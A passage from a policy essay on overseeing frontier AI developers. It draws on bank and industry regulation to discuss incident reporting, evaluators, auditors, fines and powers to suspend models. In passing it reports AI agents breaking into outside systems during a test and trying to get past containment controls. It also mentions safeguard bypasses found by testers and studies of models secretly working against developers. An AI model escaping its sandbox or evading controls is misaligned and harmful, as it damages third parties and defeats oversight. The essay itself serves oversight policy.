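Alder could instead send monthly totals of blocked attempts, grouped by what the agent tried to do and which control stopped it. It would write an individual report only if an attempt got past at least two controls, or if a person stopped it by chance. The authority could then notice that attempts to reach outside servers had tripled since the last model update, without reading 3,000 individual reports.

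Under-reporting of actual incidents is currently a greater risk than over-reporting. The state laws cover few companies and define incidents so narrowly that the state offices are unlikely to receive hundreds of reports. The states have room to start with a broader definition and narrow it later, as the EU's financial authorities did with their draft criteria for major incidents.

### Secrecy and fear of lawsuits

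Gupta and colleagues give three reasons why regulators keep reports of AI trading failures confidential: to avoid destabilising markets, to protect intellectual property, and to stop other traders from exploiting what they learn. Panic is a much smaller danger for frontier AI, because customers who stop using a faulty model usually make things safer, while depositors who hear of a problem at their bank may withdraw their money and make it worse. The risk of exploitation is at least as great, because a detailed report on how someone got past a filter would help others do the same.

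This is a reason to keep the method secret until developers have fixed the flaw, but not to keep the incident secret for good. An authority could publish a short account of each serious incident after, say, 90 days, naming the developer and the general cause. It could delay publication if the flaw had not been fixed. Publishing only anonymous totals would do little to hide which developers were involved, because there are so few of them.

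Gupta and colleagues propose a partly public database that only regulators can add to. It would have 15 mandatory fields and leave out dates and times, so that traders couldn't work out which firm was involved. They tested their analysis on 2,999 synthetic incidents, which shows that it runs but not that regulators would contribute or that real data would be useful. Leaving out dates would be a mistake for frontier AI. If agents from three developers break into outside systems in the same week, the timing may be the best clue that the incidents share a cause, such as a flaw in a common test environment.

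Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a victim's lawyer can still ask for the report. The American act on cyber incidents bars courts from admitting a report as evidence and bars regulators from punishing the company using information obtained solely through the report. Records that the company didn't create for the report, such as its server logs, are still available to the court.

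AI laws should copy this protection for reports that arrive on time. It removes a reason to wait for the lawyers without giving the company immunity for what it did. Victims such as Medicare could still use the logs to sue. A developer might report quickly just to shield an embarrassing document, but it would gain little because investigators could still get the facts.

### A common form

From January 2027, a developer like Alder might have to report the same incident to California, New York, the European Commission and perhaps Illinois, with different deadlines. International banks have had this problem for years. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, responded in April 2025 with the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE.

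FIRE is a standard set of fields that authorities can build into their own forms. It covers who is reporting, what happened, what the effects were and how the incident ended. A bank can add to the same form as it learns more. Many fields are optional, and each authority still decides which incidents count and when reports are due. FIRE is easier to adopt because no country has to change its law first, but a bank may still have to report an incident in one country and not in another.

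The states could agree on a common form for AI even more easily, since they already ask for nearly the same information. If a developer follows an equivalent federal standard instead, New York requires it to send the state a copy of each report at the same time, so the state would still receive reports if a federal agency became the main recipient.

FIRE's existing fields would cover the dates, effects and causes of an AI incident. An AI version would need several more:

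- the model and version, and whether the developer had released it;
- whether safeguards were on and which ones failed;
- how many agents took part and what they had permission to do;
- when the first unauthorised action took place and when the developer cut off access;
- whether anyone copied the weights;
- which outside organisations were affected and when the developer told them.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and Freshfields reports that the Commission wants its incident monitoring to align with that framework wherever possible. The framework could supply the general fields of an incident report, but the authorities that oversee frontier developers would have to supply those specific to AI agents and model weights.

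A common form would also make a staged deadline practical. Alder could send the basic facts to every authority within 24 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had occurred, send an update after 72 hours, and explain the cause within a month. Early reports would contain mistakes, so the authority should let Alder correct them without penalty. Under this schedule, OpenAI would have had to send a first notice about the Hugging Face incident by 21 July, two weeks before California's deadline.

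## Choosing who checks compliance

Incident reports, test results and repair plans do little good unless somebody outside the company checks them. US brokers answer to a body that they fund. Banks answer to public agencies, which assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. Companies listed on a stock exchange hire private auditors. All three arrangements have failed at least once in finance, and somebody has proposed or started an AI version of each.

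| Arrangement | Original | AI version | Who pays | Access and powers | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded body | Self-regulatory bodies for US brokers and the power grid | Demis Hassabis's standards body | The industry | Compulsory for brokers and utilities, voluntary at first for AI | Leniency towards large members |
| Public agency | Bank and aviation regulators | Dario Amodei's proposed agency | Taxes or compulsory fees | Set by law, including the power to refuse approval | Reliance on Boeing's staff before the 737 MAX crashes |
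| Resident examiners | Federal Reserve teams at the largest banks | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The public supervisor in banking; the developer or the evaluator in AI | Nearly unlimited access in banking, negotiated access in AI | Late action on Silicon Valley Bank |
| Private auditors | Company auditors and credit-rating agencies | Audits in Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord | Usually the company under review | Set by contract, sometimes with a legal minimum | Top ratings for bad mortgage securities |

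### Industry bodies for brokers and power companies

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. A firm that deals with the public must join, pay fees and open its records to FINRA's examiners, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. FINRA writes its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch told AFP (*Китай ще ни изпревари*, 2026).

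Critics accuse FINRA of regulatory capture, meaning that it has come to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral, but it worked from public records.

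A public regulator might not have done better. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and still missed his fraud. FINRA, which examined his brokerage, missed it too.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the high-voltage power grid. It began in 1968 as an association whose standards were voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made such standards compulsory. NERC drafts them and the industry votes on them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve them. The commission can also order NERC to write a standard. After gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013, the commission gave NERC 90 days to produce a rule on physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

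FINRA and NERC both collect compulsory fees, so a firm that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its money. They also have far more members than a similar body for AI developers would. If five developers split that body's budget equally, each would supply 20%, and the body would find it hard to expel any of them. Brokers and utilities also benefit from a strict regulator, because a dishonest broker scares away other brokers' customers and a careless utility can cause blackouts at neighbouring utilities. AI developers have less of this incentive. A disaster at one would bring stricter laws for all of them, but until then the developer that moves fastest may win the market.

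### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury's plan

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modeled on FINRA. Leading developers would fund it. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

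The chief executive of Microsoft backed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation, preferred it to direct federal control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a precise roadmap from voluntary to compulsory testing, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. NERC's history supports his call for a roadmap, since its standards stayed voluntary for almost 40 years and became law only after a disaster.

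The developers had their own reasons to want a settled process. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models, and OpenAI changed its latest model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the report, published in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but its funding and the SEC's role were undecided.

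The choice of the SEC is odd, because AI models aren't securities. Kahn explains it by saying that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, but that overlooks the energy commission's authority over NERC. The SEC has long experience of this kind of oversight, but Congress would probably have to extend the powers of any agency it chose to cover AI. AFP adds that even a purely private body would need a law, because rivals who agree on when to release products could be accused of collusion.

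Administration officials internally circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk then raised concerns with President Trump and stalled the plan, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. If this account is right, Musk's support for Hassabis in July didn't extend to the version the White House was considering.

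By the end of September the administration had chosen self-regulation, with no regulator to oversee it. Trump rejected new federal rules at a meeting with technology executives on 29 September, and Bessent told Axios that week that the laboratories should regulate themselves, according to El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي*. Earlier that month, Bessent had warned Congress against letting the large laboratories capture their regulator, according to FedScoop. He worried that they would stifle innovation, for example by writing rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. The seats Hassabis proposes for open-source developers address this concern only in part, because the companies that such rules protect would fund his proposed body.

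A FINRA for AI is still possible. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a standards body with or without the administration, according to people familiar with the talks cited in CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), and has mentioned the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027.

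### A public agency

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. A public agency like this can demand access by law, and it doesn't depend on any company's willingness to pay.

A government agency may still depend on the expertise of the companies it checks. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. Boeing's staff played a large part in certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after software that FAA officials had not fully understood pushed their noses down. An AI agency would be tempted to delegate too, and the gap in expertise between it and the companies might be wider.

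A public agency is also exposed to politics. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, lost its director in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A government will struggle to find anyone who understands frontier developers if it rules out people who have worked at one, and it can't build up its own knowledge if it changes the director every few months.

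Britain's AI Security Institute has the experts to test AI models but no legal right of access to them. It found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance. Requiring OpenAI to give the institute the final version and enough time to test it would delay the company by a few days.

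New York's new office for frontier AI has a firmer legal basis, and it could borrow methods and staff from the bank examiners in its department. But it mainly receives disclosure statements and incident reports, so it would also need testers and access to the models to check their abilities.

### How resident examiners work

In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned between 15 and 20 people to each of the eight largest US banking groups. Each team plans its work a year ahead. It reads the bank's daily, weekly and monthly risk reports and meets the bank's staff, from directors down to specialists. When something looks wrong, the team examines it more closely. Examiners can ask for almost any document, and they send the bank written findings that it has to resolve. Such teams can work inside or outside the bank's offices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator,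 has stationed examiners there permanently, while British supervisors tend not to.

Several researchers want the same for AI. Peter Wills argued in 2025 that supervisors with broad access and discretion suit frontier developers better than fixed rules alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes 10 to 12 federal examiners at a fictional developer. Because they are always on site, they notice when a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. They also independently estimate how much research the company has automated and compare that with what the company reports.

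In this fictional scenario, a separate group of federal specialists tests every developer's models so that it can compare the developers. When the specialists disagree with a company about a model's hacking ability, the lead examiner sends a letter of findings, and the company has seven days to respond. Because the scenario is invented, it isn't evidence that the system would work, but the staffing is realistic. Twelve developers would need 120 to 144 resident examiners, about as many as the Federal Reserve had at its eight largest banks.

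Continuous access would be more useful in AI than in most industries because some of the worst risks arise before release, when a developer uses its newest model for its own research. A test 30 days before release comes too late for those risks.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the limits of access

Examiners can find a problem without getting it fixed in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021, supervisors had criticised the bank's planning for a cash shortage, and in 2022 they criticised its board and risk management. They then started drafting an agreement to require improvements, but had not finished it when customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day.

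In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed a culture in which supervisors gathered more and more evidence before they acted. The bank's chief executive also sat on the board of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank. Directors in his position have no say in supervision, and the Federal Reserve didn't find that he had interfered, but the arrangement looked bad.

Examiners can also become too close to the people they examine. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Staff told him they had been reluctant to challenge the banks, and one said that capture had set in within three weeks.

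Supervisors use several methods to keep examiners from growing too close to the firms they check. They can move examiners to a different firm at least every five years, have a second team review their work, and examine one subject at many firms at once. A senior US bank examiner must wait a year before taking a job at the bank they examined. Five years would be too long at an AI company, because an examiner could see several generations of models and become friends with many of its staff in that time. Rotating examiners every two years would be safer, although each new one would need a few months to learn how the company works.

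None of these methods would have made Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors act sooner. To prompt faster action, each finding needs a deadline and a consequence that follows automatically unless a senior official stops it in writing. OpenAI's agents spent three days attacking Hugging Face, so an AI examiner may have hours rather than months to act.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators would resemble resident examiners, except that the companies would choose them and agree on the terms.

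Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators responded with an open letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Financial auditors have had similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, which collapsed the following year in an accounting fraud. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

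OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

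Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff. None will check whether the company follows its own safety policies, which is the main job of a bank examiner. METR had proposed a broader survey and wanted to examine internal incidents. These are fair criticisms, but OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Outsiders will also see training data and unreleased models they could not have seen a year ago.

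The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't approve the full text.

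Apollo's terms may be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. But Apollo can publish something worrying it hears from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

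Employees need to feel able to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The law protects bank staff who speak to a federal examiner, and an AI law should give a developer's staff the same protection.

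### Private auditors and the credit-rating agencies

Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its framework could approve a weak one.

The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a one-page document promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the commitments are voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, Trump called them "morally binding", and Clayton says the government must now turn them into action. Evaluators still have an unequal relationship with the companies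 they assess and may have conflicts of interest, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could show its plans to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. They also relied on data from years when house prices kept rising. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

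The ratings also had legal value. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many pension funds could buy nothing else, so sellers needed the top rating whether or not anyone believed it. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, risked creating a similar demand. It would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, so developers would have wanted the least demanding certificate that a court would accept.

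Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring the largest developers' verifiers to hold a licence. Licensing lets the government remove a lax verifier, but a verifier that wants the developer to hire it again still has a reason to be lenient.

A better remedy is to stop the company from choosing or paying its auditor. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment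 changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a frontier model, but an AI regulator could still make all of these changes because none depends on what is being audited.

US senators proposed something similar for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis, with a public board assigning an agency to each new security. The SEC studied the idea but never adopted it, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. One objection was that agencies would have less reason to compete on the quality of their ratings if a board assigned them work. The same could happen to AI evaluators, who differ a lot in skill, so the regulator should give more work to those whose findings a second team can reproduce.

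### Five objections to an industry body

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think that a body modelled on FINRA could work but that its designers have to answer five objections first.

Nguyen and colleagues list independence first, and they compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies. FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public members more board seats than industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that those members' interests can drift towards the industry's. They would split the work into three parts. Only funders outside the industry could pay for writing the standards, while developers could pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with a civil-rights group, would carry out the evaluations.

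Supporters of Hassabis's plan can reply that most of his board would be independent and that taxpayers would save money. The stronger reply is that a ban on industry money isn't necessary. Since 2002, public companies have had to pay a fee to support the board that writes US accounting rules, so no company can punish the board by withholding a donation. Government grants and charity, which Nguyen and colleagues would presumably have to rely on, can disappear more easily than a fee required by law.

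Nguyen and colleagues raise a national security concern that has no precedent in financial regulation. FINRA's findings have never been state secrets, but an AI body would learn which models can break into which systems. Its access to every developer's unreleased models would also make it a target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to help design the tests without taking them over. The public would see a rating, the developer would see the detailed findings, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous capabilities.

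Secrecy would also shield a lazy regulator from criticism. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, and the public learned about the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after it failed. An AI authority could publish how many findings are open at each developer and how old they are, without describing them. If one developer had 31 and its rivals had ten each, the public could ask why.

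Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that allies or the public would trust a body run by American companies, especially one that ignored jobs and privacy. They would reserve seats on it for allied governments and public-interest groups. Supporters can point out that many countries already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines, as Kahn notes, although that agency is a public body and earned its reputation over decades. Making the new body responsible for jobs and privacy would distract it from preventing catastrophes, and other regulators already deal with those two issues.

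The fourth objection concerns access, which developers now grant one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements like the one that covered METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying access to funding in multi-year agreements, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. This is the best of their remedies for a voluntary scheme, because it doesn't need a new law. The agreements should also cover models that a developer uses only internally, as they recommend.

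Their last objection is that the science of testing is immature, which is why they want to certify processes. Supporters of an industry body can fairly say that this problem would affect a public agency just as much, and that the people most able to solve it work for the developers. In October, Nguyen himself wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require the government and others to take part.

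### Pay and staff who change sides

The standard US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and a frontier developer may offer an experienced researcher several times that. Financial regulators have separate pay scales because of a similar gap, though they still pay less than the banks. A private organisation can set its own salaries, which is a good argument for an industry body.

A public agency could do the same with a levy. If it employed 150 specialists at an average cost of $500,000 a year and spent another $75 million a year on computing, it would need $150 million a year. If the developers it oversees had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.15% of revenue would cover this. Alder, the invented large developer with $8 billion in revenue, would pay $12 million.

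Good pay won't stop people from moving between the authority and developers. Some movement is useful, because an evaluator who has worked at a developer knows where to look. But people who leave the authority can take confidential information with them. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the body that inspects US auditors, and these hires obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection. KPMG then improved its paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An evaluator who left for a developer could likewise reveal the secret tasks in next month's test. The authority should therefore replace the tasks that a departing evaluator has seen, and pay the evaluator to wait a year before joining a developer.

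### How to divide the work

Several bodies can share the work of checking compliance. Developers know most about testing tools, so an industry body could build them and draft technical standards. A public authority could reject a standard or order one, as the energy commission does with NERC. The authority should employ the resident examiners itself, because they need legal access and must be able to report a company to the people who can act against it. It could also assign private evaluators to test each model and pay them from the levy.

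A public authority would be slower to set up than a private body, and a hostile government could weaken it by leaving posts empty or dismissing the director. A fixed term for the director and funding from a levy outside the annual budget would help, although recent US presidents have tested such protections in court. Private evaluators with the right to publish would offer some protection, because they could still warn the public if the authority chose not to.

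Illinois could try part of this without waiting for the federal government. Its audits start in January 2028, so the legislature has a year to let the state, rather than the developer, pick the auditor. The state would have only a handful of large developers to cover, so it could assign two teams to each one in the first year and compare their findings.

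## Penalties and the power to stop a release

Bank supervisors usually start by ordering a bank to fix the problem. If that fails, they can fine the bank, act against individual managers, restrict its business and finally close it. The EU's AI Act includes most of these steps, while the American AI laws provide for modest fines and very little else.

### Orders to repair

In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million and ordered it to fix long-standing weaknesses in its risk management and data. In July 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined Citibank and its parent company another $136 million because they had made too little progress. Orders to fix problems need deadlines and a penalty for missing them, and even then a large company can take years to comply.

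The European Commission has had a similar power over the most capable AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell the developer to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk. It can also make a developer's promises binding. A developer that ignores the Commission risks a fine. California's SB 53 provides only for a penalty, which the attorney general has to seek in court.

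### Fines

British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, more than four years after its failed IT migration. The fine would have been £69.5 million if the bank hadn't settled. The failure cost TSB about £330 million in 2018, so the bank had a strong reason to avoid another one whatever the regulators did. A developer whose agents break into another company suffers much less of the damage, so fines have to provide more of the incentive to prevent it.

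In New York, a developer with $47 billion in yearly revenue, or about $89,000 a minute, would pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 had allowed ten times as much. The table compares these maximums with those in other rules, including the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

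| Rule | Maximum | Cost to this developer | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), one violation lasting 30 days | $1 million a day | $30 million | 5.6 hours |
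| DORA, critical supplier that withholds information | 1% of average daily turnover, for up to six months | About $235 million | 1.8 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 45 days | $10 million a day | $450 million | 3.5 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), the same | $20 million a day | $900 million | 7 days |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.41 billion | 11 days |

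Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model adds 10% to this developer's revenue, or $12.9 million a day, and skipping a required test allows its release 30 days early. The developer would gain about $386 million. New York's $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every violation. The EU's maximum fine would, if the developer thought it had at least a 27% chance of paying it ($386 million ÷ $1.41 billion). This estimate overstates the gain because it uses revenue instead of profit, but it is almost 400 times New York's fine.

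Even a penalty of $10 million a day for defying a federal emergency order is less than the developer would earn from the model, so the FRONTIER Act also relies on other sanctions. The attorney general could get an injunction, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and global revenue. These are better than New York's fixed amounts, which would hurt a company with just over $500 million in revenue far more than one with $47 billion. But very large fines give companies a reason to hide violations and fight every case in court. A regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that reports its own violation and fixes it quickly.

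### Personal responsibility of managers

Since 2016 British banks have had to assign their main responsibilities to named senior managers, whom the regulators approve in advance. If a manager doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure, the regulators can fine or ban that person. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied too readily on a supplier's assurance that it was prepared for the bank's 2018 move to a new IT platform.

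The penalties in the AI laws fall on companies. Anthropic's framework would make each developer name the officer mainly accountable for its safety policy and certify every year that it had followed the policy. It proposes penalties for material misrepresentation, but doesn't specify that the officer would pay them. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty, however, covers anyone who wilfully directs a violation of an emergency order.

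The British rule would transfer well to AI developers. For example, someone at each developer should be responsible for keeping test environments isolated. If a contractor accidentally connected one to the internet, the regulator could ask the responsible person what checks they had made. That person would be liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care.

One objection is that companies will let a technical manager take the blame to protect the people who set the deadlines. An outside review of TSB's migration criticised the board for not challenging the plan enough, but Abarca was the only person the regulators fined. AI rules should therefore also name the executive who decides when to release a model, often the chief executive.

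### Restricting the business

In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management. The cap lasted until June 2025. India's central bank used a restriction that would suit AI regulation better. In December 2020, it stopped HDFC Bank from launching digital products and issuing new credit cards after repeated outages. Existing customers kept their service, and the central bank lifted the last restrictions in March 2022.

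For a fast-growing developer, a freeze can cost more than any fine in the table. If the $47 billion developer is doubling its revenue every year and a freeze holds sales flat for six months, it loses about $4.6 billion in sales, more than three times the EU's maximum fine.

Anthropic's framework includes a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects its violations. The FRONTIER Act would also allow partial restrictions. According to the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could limit an order to particular customers, uses or means of access, or make it depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For instance, the government could stop a model from running commands on outside computers but let people keep using it for writing.

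Restricting part of a service does not reduce the danger from the part that continues, so a freeze on new models is appropriate for a developer with poor controls whose current model is fairly safe.

### Who can take a model off the market

The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its turnover. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. No US federal law gives an agency an equivalent power designed for AI, but several bills would.

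Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as California does. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without warning if there was no time to give one. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Rep. Lori Trahan's office notes that the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. However, the Secretary could choose an officer to run the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

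Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide whether to block a model. NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's reporting, says the government could block a model only if a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent. The catastrophe would have to be on roughly the scale set in California's law (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and be caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

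PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million would not meet the threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bill deals with future risk, so this doesn't make the threshold wrong, but a government that has seen only smaller incidents may struggle to convince a judge that a far worse one is imminent. The threshold suits a complete shutdown, but cutting off an agent's access to outside systems burdens the developer much less and should require less proof.

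The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not cover it.

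US banking law has a better procedure than either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. A regulator can serve a bank with a temporary order that takes effect immediately, and the bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it. An AI law could do the same, so that the government could act within hours and a judge could examine its evidence soon afterwards.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

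On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models it had released days earlier, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign from American users on that scale, so it switched off both models for everyone.

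The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the finding came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic stood to gain from that argument, but the government published no evidence against it.

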